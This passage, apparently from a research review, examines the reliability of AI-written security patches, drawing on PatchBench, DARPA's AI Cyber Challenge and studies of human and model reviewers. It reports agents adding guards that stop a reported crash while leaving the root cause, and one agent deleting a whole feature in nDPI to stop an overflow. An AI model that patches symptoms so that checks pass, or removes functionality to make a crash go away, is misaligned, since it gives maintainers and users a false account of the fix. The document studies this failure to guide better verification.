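Checking only the original crash would also have ranked the agents wrongly, since GPT-5 stopped far more crashes than Gemini 3.5 Flash but solved slightly fewer tasks. Increasing the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task raised Codex's solve rate only from 59.2% to 61.5%. Solve rates would probably be higher on ordinary vulnerabilities, because the researchers excluded vulnerabilities with a fix on the stack trace.

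Codex produced 81 patches that stopped the original crash but failed the other checks. In 41 of them, it added a guard near the crash, such as a bounds check, that other inputs could get around. Some agents removed the feature instead. In nDPI, a library that analyses network traffic, one agent prevented an overflow by deleting the whole block of code that extracts data about encrypted connections.

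An example from an older benchmark shows how a guard can turn a crash into a silent error. The program is mruby, a small version of the Ruby language. Its compiler translates Ruby code into instructions that its virtual machine runs.

1. When a call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler should pack them into one array. Because of a wrong constant, it fails to do this for certain assignments with exactly 15.
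2. The virtual machine sees 15 arguments and assumes that the first is the packed array.
3. It treats an ordinary value as an array, reads memory it shouldn't, and crashes.

The developers corrected the condition in the compiler. The agent instead made the virtual machine check that the first argument is an array, which stops the reported crash. But if the first argument is an ordinary array, the check passes, the machine uses that array's contents as the entire list of arguments, and the program keeps running with the wrong data.

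Patches from the repair tool *CodeMechanic* show a similar gap between stopping an attack and repairing the program. The tool produced 51 patches that stopped the reported problem, but a manual audit in *CodeMechanic* (2026) found that 17 of them broke intended functionality. Another 17 behaved the same as the developers' repairs, and the remaining 17 were acceptable but more limited.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

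DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year competition for systems that find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. The seven finalists worked on open-source projects such as the download tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the finalists found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities and patched 43. Patches took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. The 43 patched vulnerabilities are 68% of those planted and 80% of those found, though DARPA incorrectly gives the 68% as a share of those identified.

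The finalists also found real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. DARPA counts 18 of these and patches for 11 of them. CyberScoop reported that all 11 were in Java projects and that none of the six vulnerabilities in C projects received a patch. A later analysis, *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2026), counts 25 real vulnerabilities and 12 patches.

The totals combine the best results of seven teams, and individual systems were less reliable. The share of a team's submitted patches that were correct ranged from 23.3% to 100%. The same analysis also tested two ordinary agents, giving them the crashing inputs and reports for all 63 planted vulnerabilities. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had three runs at each vulnerability. Two people reviewed every patch that passed the automatic checks. The winning team's account, *ATLANTIS* (2025), gives comparable figures for its entry in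 the final.

| System | Vulnerabilities with a patch that passed automatic checks | Vulnerabilities with a patch that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 33 |
| MultiRetrieval, a simple security agent | 57 | 31 |
| Atlantis, the winner | 42 | 31 |

Several of the rejected patches treated symptoms. When a program was stuck in an endless loop, the agents often added a fixed limit on the number of repetitions without fixing the cause. One patch to an image library removed a crash but produced wrong colours at the edges of pictures, an error that the library's tests didn't check for.

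The competition provides less evidence about medical software than its publicity suggests. ARPA-H, the health research agency that helped run it, presented the results in *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. But the three health-care projects in the final, including two for storing medical images, contained no planted vulnerabilities, so the figure of 43 patches includes none for them.

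A trial on defence software comes closer to a regulated setting, but the tool it tested only locates faults and doesn't write patches. In *Industrial Application of Deep Learning based Fault Localization with Mutation Features*, Yang, Lee and colleagues used aerospace, ship and guided-weapon systems from the South Korean company LIG Nex1. Their tool, a neural network trained on test results rather than a language model, ranked the faulty function first in 90.97% of cases. The researchers had to plant the faults because the company's real defect records were confidential. Pearson and colleagues showed that planted faults can be a poor guide to real ones, and similar secrecy elsewhere would make better evidence hard to publish.

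### How people review AI patches

Reviewers can distrust a patch because a model wrote it. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) showed 79 Master's students and 14 professionals two model-written patches for each of four vulnerabilities and asked them to choose one. They then told participants, falsely, that a person had written one patch and a model the other, and let them choose again.

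Participants switched to the other patch in 17.2% of cases after hearing that a model had written the one they chose, and in 6.5% after hearing that a person had. Students made nearly all the switches. The professionals switched in two of 28 cases either way, too few to show that experience removes the bias.

The professionals may have trusted the tests too much. They mentioned security in 27% of their explanations, compared with 49% for the students. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals took correctness for granted because they knew every patch had passed its tests. The experiment can't show whether this trust would have led them to accept a bad patch, because the researchers had already confirmed by hand that all eight patches worked.

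The study also doesn't settle how much large changes burden reviewers. The patches changed between 18 and 83 lines, and participants had 75 minutes for the whole task. About 43% said the number of changed lines had influenced them, compared with 86% for readability and 82% for added comments. The influence of comments is a reason for caution, since a model can write clear comments about a wrong diagnosis.

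For *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) watched 14 developers work with AI tools for an hour each. They recorded 2,013 actions, such as reading code or adopting a suggestion, and judged 48.8% of them to show a cognitive bias. Actions that involved a language model were more likely to be biased than others. The paper's introduction gives the rate for those actions as 56.4%, but its abstract gives 56.4% as the share of biased actions that involved a model.

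The most common bias in actions involving a model was what the researchers call instant gratification, and fixation led to the most work that developers later undid. Zhou and colleagues also cite a study in which optimism about language models led developers to trust them too much. A biased action isn't necessarily a mistake, so the 48.8% figure doesn't measure how often reviewers accept a wrong patch.

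### Can another model do the review?

A second model can review a patch in minutes, but irrelevant context can change its verdict. Shahriar and colleagues gave eight models the same code with reassuring or alarming information alongside it. On average, the task's wording shifted the results by 33.2%, an earlier verdict on the code by 23.5%, and the supposed author's reputation by 18.4%. Alarming context made the models flag more code, both vulnerable and safe, but didn't help them tell the two apart. Some models changed their verdict to "vulnerable" but couldn't identify the real vulnerability.

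The effect of an earlier verdict matters most for AI-written patches. If the reviewing model first reads the author model's confident claim that the patch is safe, it may adopt that claim. It is safer to give the reviewer the code and the failure first and hold back the author's explanation.

Two models may also make the same mistakes without seeing each other's work. In *PatchBench*, 67 of the 213 tasks were not solved by any of the 11 agents. If the agents had failed independently, the expected number of such tasks, found by multiplying their failure rates, would have been less than one. Several agents shared a model, and some tasks are hard for all agents, so this doesn't show that one model would approve another's wrong patch. Testing that would require giving one model's wrong patches to another and counting how many it accepts. Until a team has done this with its own models, it shouldn't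 treat a second model's approval as independent evidence.

### How many wrong patches get through?

The share of accepted patches that are wrong depends on how many were wrong to begin with and how many of those the checks miss:

```
share of accepted patches that are wrong = (W × m) / (R + W × m)
```

R is the number of right patches, W the number of wrong ones, and m the share of wrong patches that the checks miss. The formula assumes that the checks accept every right patch. For 1,000 patches, it gives:

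| Right patches | Wrong patches | Checks miss | Wrong patches accepted | Share of accepted patches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 200 | 10% | 20 of 820 | 2.4% |
| 800 | 200 | 40% | 80 of 880 | 9.1% |
| 500 | 500 | 10% | 50 of 550 | 9.1% |
| 500 | 500 | 40% | 200 of 700 | 28.6% |

Good checks can therefore leave as high a share of errors among accepted patches as poor checks do, if the patches they are given are worse. In *PatchBench*, Codex stopped the original crash in 207 tasks. Further checks rejected 81 of those patches and accepted 126, but a manual review found that 7.1% of the accepted ones, or about nine, still left the root cause partly unfixed. If every rejection was justified, 90 of the 207 patches were wrong and the checks missed 10% of them. The error rate among accepted patches was still 7.1% because only 57% of the 207 patches were right. If 80% had been right,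 the same miss rate would have left an error rate of 2.4%.

Those checks also compared each patch with a known correct repair. A team with a new bug doesn't have one, so its miss rate will probably be higher.

A second check helps only if it catches errors the first one misses. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patches are wrong, and two checks each accept every correct patch but miss 40% of the wrong ones. If their misses are independent, 32 wrong patches get through, and 3.8% of the accepted patches are wrong. If both miss the same patches, 80 get through and 9.1% of the accepted patches are wrong, the same as with one check.

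### Evidence to demand before accepting a patch

The failures described so far point to four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Failure it can catch |
|---|---|
| A test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code | The patch "fixes" code that already worked, or has no effect on the failure |
| A prediction about inputs outside the bug report, confirmed by running the code | The patch treats a symptom or follows the user's wrong guess |
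| A small change, with any tidying in a separate patch | The model has rewritten working code and added a new fault |
| Checks by people or tools that haven't relied on the model's diagnosis | The patch and its tests share the same mistake |

Reproducing the failure is the minimum requirement, and the mruby patch would have met it. The next step, testing the cause, would have shown that the patch didn't fix the whole problem. If the missing check in the virtual machine were the only cause, other operations with 15 arguments should work after the patch, but similar assignments to arrays still crash.

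A small change keeps the impact analysis manageable, because an engineer has to consider what each changed line used to do. But the patch for the dose program changes only one line, and the program still accepts negative numbers.

Evidence that doesn't depend on the model's diagnosis is the hardest kind to obtain, because test writers and reviewers can easily adopt the patch's explanation of the bug. To avoid this, someone can write tests from the requirements before reading the patch, or a fuzzer can generate inputs without using the diagnosis. *DeepDiff* (2026) is an attempt to automate part of this work by checking whether a security patch changes behaviour on inputs that never caused a crash. Its test set consists mostly of errors planted in developers' patches, so its results may not apply to models' mistakes.

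The evidence needed to trust a patch should depend on how much harm a failure could do. Under DO-178C, the severity of a possible failure already determines how strictly developers have to treat the software. A patch that corrects a label on a hospital's internal web page doesn't need the same checks as a patch to an infusion pump's software.

### The case for accepting patches sooner

Delay can also hurt people, because software with a known fault stays in use while engineers check the repair. Shen and colleagues cite a Google Project Zero figure that software vendors took an average of 52 days to fix vulnerabilities in 2021. The systems in DARPA's competition submitted a patch in 45 minutes on average. The two times aren't directly comparable, because a vendor also has to investigate, test and release a repair, but slow approval could use up much of the time saved.

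Human repairs are often wrong too. *How do fixes become bugs?* (Yin et al., 2011) found that at least 14.8% to 24.4% of sampled fixes to released versions of large operating systems were incorrect. Shen and colleagues audited developers' security patches for *PatchBench* and also found some that didn't remove the root cause. These findings can't be compared directly with error rates for AI patches, which were measured on different software with different checks. But they do show that it would be unreasonable to demand perfection from a model while accepting a colleague's patch after a quick look.

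If attackers are already exploiting a vulnerability, a temporary patch that blocks the known attack can be worth installing before anyone has found the root cause. The team should first check that the patch doesn't break valid uses, and keep the bug report open until someone repairs the fault. Temporary patches are riskier in a device like an infusion pump, where a patch that hides a crash may also hide a wrong dose.

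Stronger checks can be fairly quick. For each vulnerability in *PatchBench*, the researchers generated test inputs in two ten-minute fuzzing runs.
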